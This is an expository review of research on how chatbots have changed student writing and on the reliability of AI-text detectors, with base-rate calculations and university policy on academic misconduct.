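Most reports still don't contain these words. Even if every use of *underscore* came from a different report, it appeared in fewer than 5% of the newer reports, and *enhance* appeared in at most 16%.

The team also split each report into fifths, which roughly match its sections, and calculated the probability that each fifth belonged with the older student reports.

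| Part of the report | 2021–2022 | 2024–2025 | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth (introduction) | 32.6% | 26.9% | −5.7 | −17.5% |
| Second (data) | 91.5% | 85.6% | −5.9 | −6.4% |
| Third (methods) | 97.2% | 93.5% | −3.7 | −3.8% |
| Fourth (results) | 94.3% | 87.5% | −6.8 | −7.2% |
| Last fifth (discussion) | 75.2% | 61.0% | −14.2 | −18.8% |

Colando and colleagues conclude that introductions and discussions changed most. This is clearly true of discussions, but it is true of introductions only in relative terms. In percentage points, introductions changed less than the data and results sections. Their relative change is large partly because they hardly resembled the rest of a student report even before ChatGPT. The map gives some further support for the conclusion about introductions, since a few had begun to overlap with the chatbot texts by spring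 2025.

Students may seek help with the introduction and conclusion because the assignment requires only written text for these sections, while the middle sections also need code, graphs and output. Colando and colleagues suggest that students may be unsure how to write an introduction or conclusion, or may think these sections matter less.

### Do the chatbot texts suit the comparison?

Differences in genre probably inflate the 99.46% accuracy. None of the chatbot texts answers the students' assignment. Students writing a report on bike rentals have to state how many observations there are and whether a distribution is skewed, which calls for the "there are" and "is" constructions that LDA associates with people. The continuation of a journal article may not need these constructions. The average chatbot text is also under 600 tokens long, while the average student report is about 1,800.

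A simple check would be to add the human continuations of the same journal articles to the map. If LDA grouped those with the chatbot text too, its groupings would largely reflect genre. Genre probably isn't the only factor, because DeLuca, Reinhart and colleagues had models write report introductions and complete data analysis reports in *Developing Students' Statistical Expertise Through Writing in the Age of AI*, and still found distinct differences from human writing.

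Genre can't explain the rise in participles and word length over time, because that rise comes from comparing student reports only with each other. But genre does weaken the finding that few reports look wholly AI-written. If a student submitted ChatGPT's answer to the assignment, the report would still contain counts of observations and descriptions of residual plots, so it might also fall between the groups. Placing chatbots' own answers to the assignment on the map would show whether it does.

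The finding fits other evidence about how students use chatbots. *Given permission to use AI, most college students show surprising restraint* (Petrova, 2026) reports that students in writing classes that allowed AI mostly used it to brainstorm and do research, not to write whole essays.

### Psychology reports over ten years

Mak and Walasek (2025), in *Style, Sentiment, and Quality of Undergraduate Writing in the AI Era*, compared texts that were better matched for genre. They studied 4,820 research reports by 2,000 psychology undergraduates from 2016 to 2025, and had GPT models rewrite some of those submitted before ChatGPT. The rewrites were closer than the originals to the post-ChatGPT reports in style and sentiment. Chatbot rewriting could therefore produce the change, but the study doesn't show how many students used a chatbot that way.

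Because the reports span ten years, the researchers could also account for changes already under way. Suppose nominalizations had been rising by one per 1,000 words each year and reached 46 per 1,000 in 2022. That trend alone would bring them to 49 by 2025. If the actual figure were 55, only six of the nine added since 2022 would need another explanation. Mak and Walasek found that the reports became more formal than expected from the earlier trend.

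The reports also became more positive, whatever their topic and whether or not their results were statistically significant. Students with non-significant results had no obvious reason to write more positively than similar students did in 2019. Chatbots, however, tend to add approval to academic prose, as GPT-4o did in the tests by Mansfield and colleagues.

Mak and Walasek found that the use of eight words associated with ChatGPT, including *delve*, *crucial* and *intricate*, rose sharply until 2024 and then fell in 2025. They suggest that students may have started removing telltale words. Newer chatbots may also use those words less. Either way, the drop is poor evidence that students stopped using AI, and a word list from 2023 is an unreliable measure of AI use in 2025. Asking students to declare their AI use worked even less well, since none did despite clear guidelines.

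Grades and examiners' feedback didn't change noticeably. The University of Warwick's *Positive & Polished* suggests reasoning and argument may still matter more to examiners than surface style. Or examiners may judge students partly against one another, so that grades stay level when everyone's prose becomes more polished.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, Chirikov (2026) analyzed more than 500,000 grades from 319 courses at a large Texas university. Chirikov reports that the share of A grades rose 13 percentage points more in writing- and coding-heavy courses than in the others. The difference was larger where homework counted for more of the grade, which is hard to explain if students had simply learned more.

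The two results can both be true, since Mak and Walasek studied one kind of psychology report and Chirikov studied whole courses, including coding. But stable grades in one department don't rule out that chatbots affect grades.

### Essays in an online course

The change was more abrupt in a free online course on AI ethics run by the University of Helsinki. In *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers*, Leppänen, Aunimo and colleagues (2025) examined 56,878 English-language essays by 3,582 participants. The questions stayed the same, but the average essay grew from 150 tokens before ChatGPT's release to 230 a year or more after it, with a sharp jump around March 2023.

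*Foster* became 10.8 times as common, *delve* 10.5 times and *crucial* 7.6 times. *Delve* was still rare, with roughly one use in every 150 of the later essays, compared with about one in every seven for *foster*.

Leppänen and colleagues also report that vocabulary became less varied, based on a fall in the type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total) from 0.617 to 0.577. But this ratio tends to fall as essays get longer, whoever writes them, so Colando and colleagues left it out of their analysis.

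Another result may point the wrong way. The paper says that the essays became easier to read, because their Flesch Reading Ease rose from 12.7 to 15.3. The standard formula is

Reading Ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × words per sentence − 84.6 × syllables per word

At the reported 25 tokens per sentence, a score of 12.7 would require an average of two syllables per word, which is implausibly high for student essays. The figures make more sense as Flesch–Kincaid grade levels, a related measure on which higher numbers mean harder text. If so, the essays became harder to read and, as in the statistics reports, their words became longer, rising from an average of about 1.6 syllables to 1.8.

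Many participants were probably not native speakers of English. Some may have written an answer in their own language and had a chatbot translate it, which would explain the vocabulary. Leppänen and colleagues think chatbots more often wrote the answers, because translation alone wouldn't make them so much longer. The researchers also had no information about who the participants were, and the launch of ChatGPT may have attracted different people to a course on AI, but a gradual change in enrollment would not easily produce such a sudden jump. They warn against applying the result to degree courses, where students may have less opportunity or reason to cheat.

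### Doctoral dissertations

Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026, *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*) ran the AI-text detector Pangram on the abstracts of about 226,000 US STEM dissertations filed between 2019 and May 2026. According to a Chinese news report (李, 2026, *使用AI撰写论文的博士生不太可能留在学术界*), Pangram flagged 1.7% of abstracts in 2023, 18.8% in 2025 and 29.4% in the first five months of 2026. Pangram classified 90% of the flagged abstracts as entirely AI-generated.

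Any flag on a dissertation abstract from before ChatGPT would almost certainly be a false positive, and Gross and colleagues report no AI writing before 2023. A high false positive rate on ordinary scientific prose therefore can't explain the rise. But the older abstracts can't show whether the detector, Pangram, wrongly flags students who now write like a chatbot because they have read so much chatbot text. Pangram can also miss AI text that imitates another style, so the true share could be higher.

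Abstracts are short and easy to delegate, so a flagged abstract doesn't prove that a chatbot wrote the chapters. Gross and colleagues ran Pangram on a sample of full dissertations and concluded that abstracts are a reasonable guide to the rest. Still, 29% is the share of dissertations with AI writing in the abstract, not the share of all dissertation text that AI wrote.

Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclose any AI use. Even if every disclosure came from a flagged dissertation, more than four in five flagged ones would contain none. (Gross and colleagues do disclose that Claude Fable 5.1 helped draft parts of their own paper.)

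AI writing was more common among students from non-English-speaking countries and at lower-ranked programs, and it also varied by field. The same team analyzed philosophy abstracts for Weinberg (2026), in *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations*, and found AI writing in 1.3% of abstracts from 2024, 7.8% from 2025 and 11.1% from 2026. An abstract counted if Pangram attributed more than 2% of it to AI. Only about a quarter of the dissertations expected in 2026 were available for the analysis.

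Graduates who had gone to college in the United States were 17% less likely to enter academia if their abstract was flagged, according to 李. This doesn't show that using AI made them worse researchers. Gross points out that students who already planned to leave academia may have had less reason to write the dissertation themselves.

### What a change in a cohort can show

The average rise of 0.93 standard deviations in participles doesn't show how the change was distributed among students. Every student's writing could have shifted by that amount, which would suggest light editing or a general change in taste. Or a third of the students could have shifted by 2.8 while the rest didn't change at all, which would suggest heavy chatbot use by a minority. This is one reason a cohort's average shift can't identify who used a chatbot.

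The most likely cause is that students use chatbots for coursework. Colando and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of more than 95,000 students at 20 US research universities, in which two-thirds had used generative AI that academic year and 37% used it regularly. *Research paper: Undergraduate usage of generative AI in spring 2026* reports that 84% of students surveyed at one university used it at least weekly. Students may also be imitating AI text they read online or learning English partly from chatbots. Changes in who enrolls or in how teachers explain assignments could add to the effect.

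Psychology reports in Britain, statistics reports in Pittsburgh and essays in an online course in Finland all moved towards known chatbot habits within about two years, which makes coincidence unlikely. This evidence doesn't show which stage of training gave the chatbots those habits.

### Expert style without expertise

Colando and colleagues describe the grammar of the newer reports as more expert-like. They did not check whether the statistics were correct, and they did not use the students' grades.

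One student in the collection wrote, "Given the R² value of 0.05351, the model is very weak." The model explained only about 5% of the variation in the outcome, so the student was right, and the sentence is easy to understand. A chatbot might write, "The model provides valuable insights into the complex interplay of factors shaping household income." That sentence has longer words and a participle, but it doesn't tell the reader that the model is weak.

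Experts write more formally than beginners on average, partly because they have more complicated things to say. They also adapt to their readers. About a third of the expert articles came from *CHANCE*, a statistics magazine for a general audience, and the expert articles overall used *be* as a main verb more than the students or the chatbots did. Colando and colleagues cite a theory in which writers progress from stating what they know, to working out ideas by writing, to anticipating how a reader will understand them. A student still at the first stage can use a chatbot to produce a report that looks like the work of a writer at the last stage.

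Whether that matters depends on what the assignment is for. If students write to find gaps in their own understanding, using a chatbot that hides those gaps defeats the purpose. If they are learning to present results to a client, more polished prose could be an improvement, as long as the analysis is right and the client can follow it. Students given the Carnegie Mellon assignment have to write a report fit for a client or an academic journal, but they are also told that professional writing shouldn't be needlessly complicated.

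The grading scheme already favors statistical judgment over polish. The introduction and conclusion, where students have most reason to seek help with prose, are worth 19 of 100 points, while modeling is worth 38. This weighting only helps if the grader can distinguish that judgment from polished prose. When Cambridge researchers had leading AI models grade undergraduate essays, the models matched the human degree classification only about half the time and rewarded "style over substance", according to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*.

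Colando and colleagues would keep some projects, because a written exam can't test a whole analysis from start to finish. They suggest setting short exercises on particular sections, such as writing an introduction from supplied background and results, and having students find the unstated assumptions in a chatbot's analysis. They also suggest oral exams. These take a lot of staff time and make some students anxious, but a student who wrote that a model was "underscored by an F-test" would have to explain in the exam what the test compares.

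## What a text can show about one student

Suppose an instructor thinks a student's essay on rent control sounds like a chatbot. That suspicion combines four questions, and the essay's style helps answer only some of them.

| Question | What style can contribute | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the student use a chatbot? | Some evidence, if the chatbot wrote or rewrote much of the final text | The student's account, saved chats |
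| What did they use it for? | Little, since a rewritten draft and a text generated from scratch can look alike | Drafts, version history |
| Whose ideas are in the essay? | Almost nothing | Notes, sources, a conversation about the argument |
| Did the student break a rule? | Nothing by itself | The assignment's rules, compared with what the student did |

Knowing only that a student used a chatbot is no longer very informative. HEPI, a British higher education think tank, found in its *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (2026) that 95% of 1,054 UK undergraduates use AI and 94% use it for assessed work. According to AcademicJobs, only 12% put AI text directly into what they submit. Many other uses, such as asking a chatbot to explain a theory, leave no trace in the wording.

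### How often a flag is right

If a chatbot wrote 25 (5%) of 500 essays, a detector that catches 95% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones will flag about 24 of each. A flagged student then has about an even chance of being innocent. If the false positive rate is 0.5% instead, the detector will wrongly flag only two or three human essays, and about nine in ten flags will be correct.

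The general formula is

chance that a flag is right = s × c / (s × c + (1 − s) × f)

where s is the share of essays that a chatbot wrote, c is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the false positive rate. With c at 95%, the results are:

| Share of essays that are AI-written | Flags that are right, at 5% false positives | Flags that are right, at 0.5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
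| 1% | 16% | 66% |
| 5% | 50% | 91% |
| 30% | 89% | 99% |

An instructor can look up a detector's advertised error rate but rarely knows what share of the class's essays are AI-written. Mount Royal University in Canada warns its staff that even when a detector flags 90% of AI essays and only 1% of human ones, the chance that a flag is right can be below 50% or above 95%, depending on that share. Those two figures correspond to classes where roughly 1% and 20% of the essays are AI-written.

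The risk also adds up over a degree. At a 0.5% false positive rate, a student who writes 40 essays without AI has an 18% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because students whose normal style resembles a chatbot's are likely to be flagged repeatedly. Most students therefore face less risk than this, while a few face much more and may look like repeat offenders.

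### False positives on student writing

The best-known evidence against detectors is a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, who ran seven of them on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-generated. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) still uses that figure to argue against detection. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that one detector flagged nearly 98%.

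The same detectors made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that reprints the study, links the errors on TOEFL essays to predictable wording. The essays that all seven detectors flagged had especially low perplexity, as one would expect from writers with a limited vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, the detectors flagged fewer of them.

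Those results are now mainly of historical interest because the leading detectors have changed. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), the best recent test on applicants' writing, Isley, Gaebler and Goel ran GPTZero and Pangram on essays of 250 to 500 words from applicants to an American master's program in public policy. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so flags on the essays from 2020 to 2022 are almost certainly false positives.

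| Verdict counted as a flag | False positives per essay | Applicants with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

An office that treats the label "mixed" as proof of AI use would wrongly suspect about one in ten honest applicants, compared with fewer than one in a hundred if it did not.

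By 2025, GPTZero was flagging 29.4% of the essays. If its false positive rate is still no higher than 0.3%, only about one flag in 100 is wrong, a very different situation from the coin flip in the example above. (As with the dissertation abstracts, this leaves out people who have since picked up a chatbot's style.)

Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who submitted TOEFL or IELTS scores. This contradicts the 2023 result, but applicants to a competitive American graduate program probably write better English than many language learners. The new result is reassuring about these detectors for writers at that level, but it doesn't settle whether a first-year student who is still learning English is more likely to be falsely flagged.

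A detector with the same error rate for two groups can still affect one more than the other. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. A penalty based on flags would affect a larger share of international applicants even if every flag were correct.

Free detectors can be much worse. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 of them on documents that non-native speakers had sent to an academic editing service. On documents from before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for a simple predictability score, with Fast-DetectGPT at 25.2%. The team used the detectors' default settings, so the 100% rate probably means that the threshold was wrong for academic prose. But an instructor who pastes an essay into a free detector usually gets the default settings too. The study had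 no comparison group of native speakers, so it can't show bias against non-native ones.

Researchers have studied other groups less. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026), a detector built for GPT-2 flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of other posts. The difference was statistically significant, but the detector dates from 2019, so the result is weak evidence about current products.

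How an instructor prepares the file can also affect the verdict. Isley and colleagues removed headers and essay questions from the applicants' files before the final analysis. This changed the verdict on 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to not AI.

Instructors who give up detectors will still suspect some essays, and most people's suspicions are less accurate than a detector's. In the same study, five admissions officers judged a set of essays, half of which GPTZero had classed as human and half as AI. Their results imply that they suspected roughly 72% of the AI essays and 33% of the human ones. If they read the 500 essays in the earlier example, they would suspect about 18 AI essays and 159 human ones, and nine in ten of their suspicions would be wrong. The experienced readers that Russell and colleagues tested did far better, but instructors can't easily find out whether they are that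 good themselves.

### Editing, translation and outlines

Most tests compare purely human text with purely AI text, but many student essays are neither. *Watermark in the Classroom* (2025) lists seven requests a student might make of a chatbot, ranging from correcting only spelling and grammar, through rephrasing for clarity, to writing the whole essay. A course could reasonably allow any of them except the last, so whether an edited essay breaks the rules can depend on the course.

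Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) show in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* how poorly an AI detector's flag separates these uses. They had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015 in four fields, and also write new abstracts from the articles.

| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original human abstract | 0% | 0% |
| Human abstract that Gemini rewrote | 64% | 38% |
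| New abstract that Gemini wrote from the article | 97% | 84% |

Karr and colleagues call the rewriting "light", but the prompt asked Gemini to improve the prose and required at least some changes. The result doesn't show what happens when a student uses a chatbot only to fix commas.

Allowing students to rewrite their drafts with a chatbot changes the base-rate calculation. Suppose that, in a course of 500 students, 25 submit fully AI-written essays and another 100 have a chatbot rewrite their own drafts, which the course allows. At Pangram's rates, the detector would flag about 24 of the first group's essays and 64 of the second's. Nearly three-quarters of the flags would fall on students who followed the rules, even if the detector never flagged a purely human essay.

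Among abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 26.6% of those in theology and 2.1% of those in chemistry. Neither detector flagged any older abstracts in any field, so greater use of AI by theologians since 2023 would explain the difference at least as well as Karr and colleagues' interpretation that detectors treat fields unevenly.

Other tests gave different results for light editing. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) reports that detectors often flag human text after very minor AI polishing. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and Jari, 2025) reports that the best commercial detector, Originality.ai, was 92% accurate on ordinary articles but only 12% accurate on human articles that certain models had slightly polished.

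*SnapJudge* (2026) presents a detector with a separate category for polished text. It classified 90% to 100% of AI-written peer reviews as AI-generated, but at most 3% of human reviews that a model had polished. So a detector can learn to tell the two apart, at least for scientific reviews, and an instructor should check whether theirs is designed to. Finer distinctions are harder. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* describes tests in which detectors did poorly on short passages, on texts that often alternated between human and AI sentences, and on AI sentences that people had edited.

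Translation separates wording from ideas more sharply. If a student writes an essay in Vietnamese and has a chatbot put it into English, the chatbot has written the English sentences, but the argument is entirely the student's. This might be fair assistance in a history course, but it would defeat the purpose of an English composition course. Karr and colleagues did not test translation, so their figures don't include an error rate for it.

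**An AI outline** can supply a thesis, three arguments and a counterargument, leaving the student to write every sentence. The text may then look completely human, although the chatbot did the thinking that the assignment was meant to exercise. A low detector score is therefore no evidence of original thought. It isn't strong evidence of human wording either, because Karr and colleagues found that software made to disguise AI text defeated both detectors almost completely.

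### The same style without a chatbot

Students can also pick up typical chatbot words from other people. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) found that *delve* rose after ChatGPT's release in podcasts and in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, compared with an estimate of its use without ChatGPT. Some of those speakers may have been reading scripts that a chatbot helped write.

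To reduce that problem, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared how often 20 words associated with chatbots appeared before and after 2022 in 1,326 episodes of conversational podcasts about science and technology. Fourteen of the words became more common and six became less common. Overall, their use increased moderately, while their synonyms showed no clear trend. Use of *surpass* more than doubled, but use of *crucial* fell by 25%. *Delve* rose by 47%, but it was so rare that this could be chance.

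*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives a reason to expect such borrowing: people adapt their vocabulary to a conversation partner, and do so more when they think the partner is a computer. Anderson and colleagues do not settle on a cause, because some of these words may have been spreading anyway.

The changes in speech are much smaller than those in coursework. In the Helsinki online course, *delve* became about ten times as common. Exposure alone probably can't explain an increase that large, but exposure still makes a single *delve* nearly worthless as evidence against one student.

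Schools also teach some of the same habits, such as beginning paragraphs with *furthermore*, avoiding "I" and finishing with a balanced conclusion. Karr and colleagues found that detector scores tended to rise with the share of words from the Academic Word List, a standard vocabulary list for students (a correlation of about 0.3). Their analysis included the AI rewrites, so part of the correlation may reflect Gemini's frequent use of such words.

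Help from a person can change a detector's result too. The professional editors in the study by Park and colleagues were not allowed to use AI to rewrite text. Their edits raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6%, but lowered the rate of another detector, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%. (One of the researchers works for the editing company.) A student who visits a writing center could become more or less likely to be flagged, depending on which detector the instructor uses.

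### Reading polish, neutrality and missing doubt

Downes (2026), in *Can you spot an essay written by AI?*, quotes the instructor Eval Liu's warning that relying on a checklist is "unreliable, and at times dangerous." Counting several signs doesn't fix this, because the signs are correlated. A formal writer tends to use long words, nominalizations and few pronouns, so finding all three may be little more informative than finding one.

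Polished prose is poor evidence that a student understands the material, so an instructor can credit clear writing where the assignment calls for it and judge the argument separately.

An instructor can easily misread a neutral conclusion. If the essay on rent control ends by recommending "a balanced approach", the student may have no firm view, may hold a strong view that a chatbot softened, or may have been told to consider both sides. The instructor could ask which drawback of rent control worries the student most and what evidence would change their mind, and would learn much more from the answers than from the essay's last paragraph.

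A lack of hedging doesn't show that a student is overconfident. GPT-4 hedged less than British students did, but published researchers also hedge less than those students. An instructor can mark a claim that goes beyond its evidence as unsupported, whoever wrote it.

Chatbots remove many first-person pronouns when they revise, but many instructors also ask students to leave them out. Missing personal detail is a fault in the essay if the assignment asked for the student's own experience. Otherwise, its absence means very little.

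Suspicion of AI use should also not quietly lower a student's mark. The admissions officers gave lower quality ratings to essays they thought were AI-written. Ratings fell by about 0.11 points on a six-point scale for each step up in suspicion, after Isley and colleagues adjusted for quality and the applicant's background. Whether GPTZero had classed the essay as AI made no measurable difference, so the penalty followed the officers' own impressions, which were often wrong.

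### Drafts, version history and oral questions

The OIA, which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, describes a fair procedure in *Complaints relating to AI and academic misconduct*. The university has to prove misconduct. It should tell the student in writing what they may have done wrong and share the evidence, including any detector report. It should also consider whether it became suspicious because of a disability or because English isn't the student's first language.

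The standard of proof is the balance of probability, meaning more likely than not. In the first example, a flag alone gives a 50% probability that a chatbot produced the wording, which doesn't meet the standard. At a 0.5% false positive rate, the probability is 91%, which does, but only for the claim about the wording. Where a course allows students to use a chatbot for rewriting, the university still has to show that the student did more than that.

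Drafts and notes can show how an argument developed, which a finished essay can't. Times Higher Education's *Assessing students’ academic writing when AI can produce a first draft* (2026) recommends asking students to show more of this process. But some people plan in their heads and write one draft. If a large block of text appears at once in a file's version history, it could come from a chatbot or from the student's own notes in another program. The OIA advises universities to explain what they think such data shows and let the student respond.

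A student's earlier work is useful for comparison, especially if they wrote it in class. Liu describes getting a sense of each student's voice, including how they organize arguments and cite evidence. But students improve, and an essay written in 40 minutes will differ from one written over three weeks. The OIA says students should know which earlier pieces the university is using so that they can explain any differences.

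Oral questions come closest to testing whether the student understands the ideas. They don't show where the ideas came from, because a student can learn a chatbot's argument well enough to defend it. An honest student can also do badly because they are nervous or wrote the essay months ago, and the OIA tells universities to allow for the delay.

These methods also put a burden on staff and students. Spending fifteen minutes with each of 500 students takes 125 hours. *The Perfect Storm*, a 2026 report by the UK's Quality Assurance Agency for Higher Education (QAA), describes staff who fear having to read long files of process evidence and students who feel constantly assessed.

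### Where universities and regulators stand

Several universities have dropped detection software. The University of Waterloo in Canada stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in September 2025. *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (University of Waterloo, 2025) reports that the detector had more than once rated human text as 100% AI in the university's own tests. Washington State University followed in February 2026 (Davis, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, 2026). Mount Royal University reports that Washington State had dismissed a third of its review board's AI cases from 2023 to 2025 because a detector result was the only evidence. The University of the Free State in South Africa announced that it would stop using all AI detection software from July 2026 (du Toit, 2026).

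HEPI's *What UK university AI policies actually do* (2026) counted keywords in 96 policies and classed 83 as mainly about education and four as mainly about detection. Of the keywords listed, *misconduct* was the second most common, after *learning*. The study shows how universities describe their approach, which may differ from how they treat a student under suspicion.

British regulators have not imposed a single policy on AI detectors. QAA found that some universities invest in them as part of a wider system and others refuse to use them, and its reviewers have generally accepted both approaches. In November 2026 the Office for Students, England's regulator, published research and guidance on AI, which it announced in *Artificial intelligence in higher education* (2026). According to Goldbach, the regulator found that students can use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high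 standard with little engagement of their own.

Dropping detectors has critics too. WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) includes the objection that not every course can replace writing with in-person assessment. Students told QAA that they want effective deterrents but also fear false accusations. Some know people who add mistakes to their work so that it looks human-written. QAA also cites a 2024 experiment at the University of Reading in which 94% of ChatGPT-written exam answers went undetected.

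The best argument for detectors is that they can help staff decide which students to interview. In the example with a 0.5% false positive rate, interviewing only the flagged students would take about six and a half hours instead of 125. Two or three of those students would be innocent, so this is fair only if staff use the interview to find out what happened and not as a formality before a penalty. Interviewing only flagged students would also miss anyone who took the ideas from a chatbot but wrote the sentences alone.
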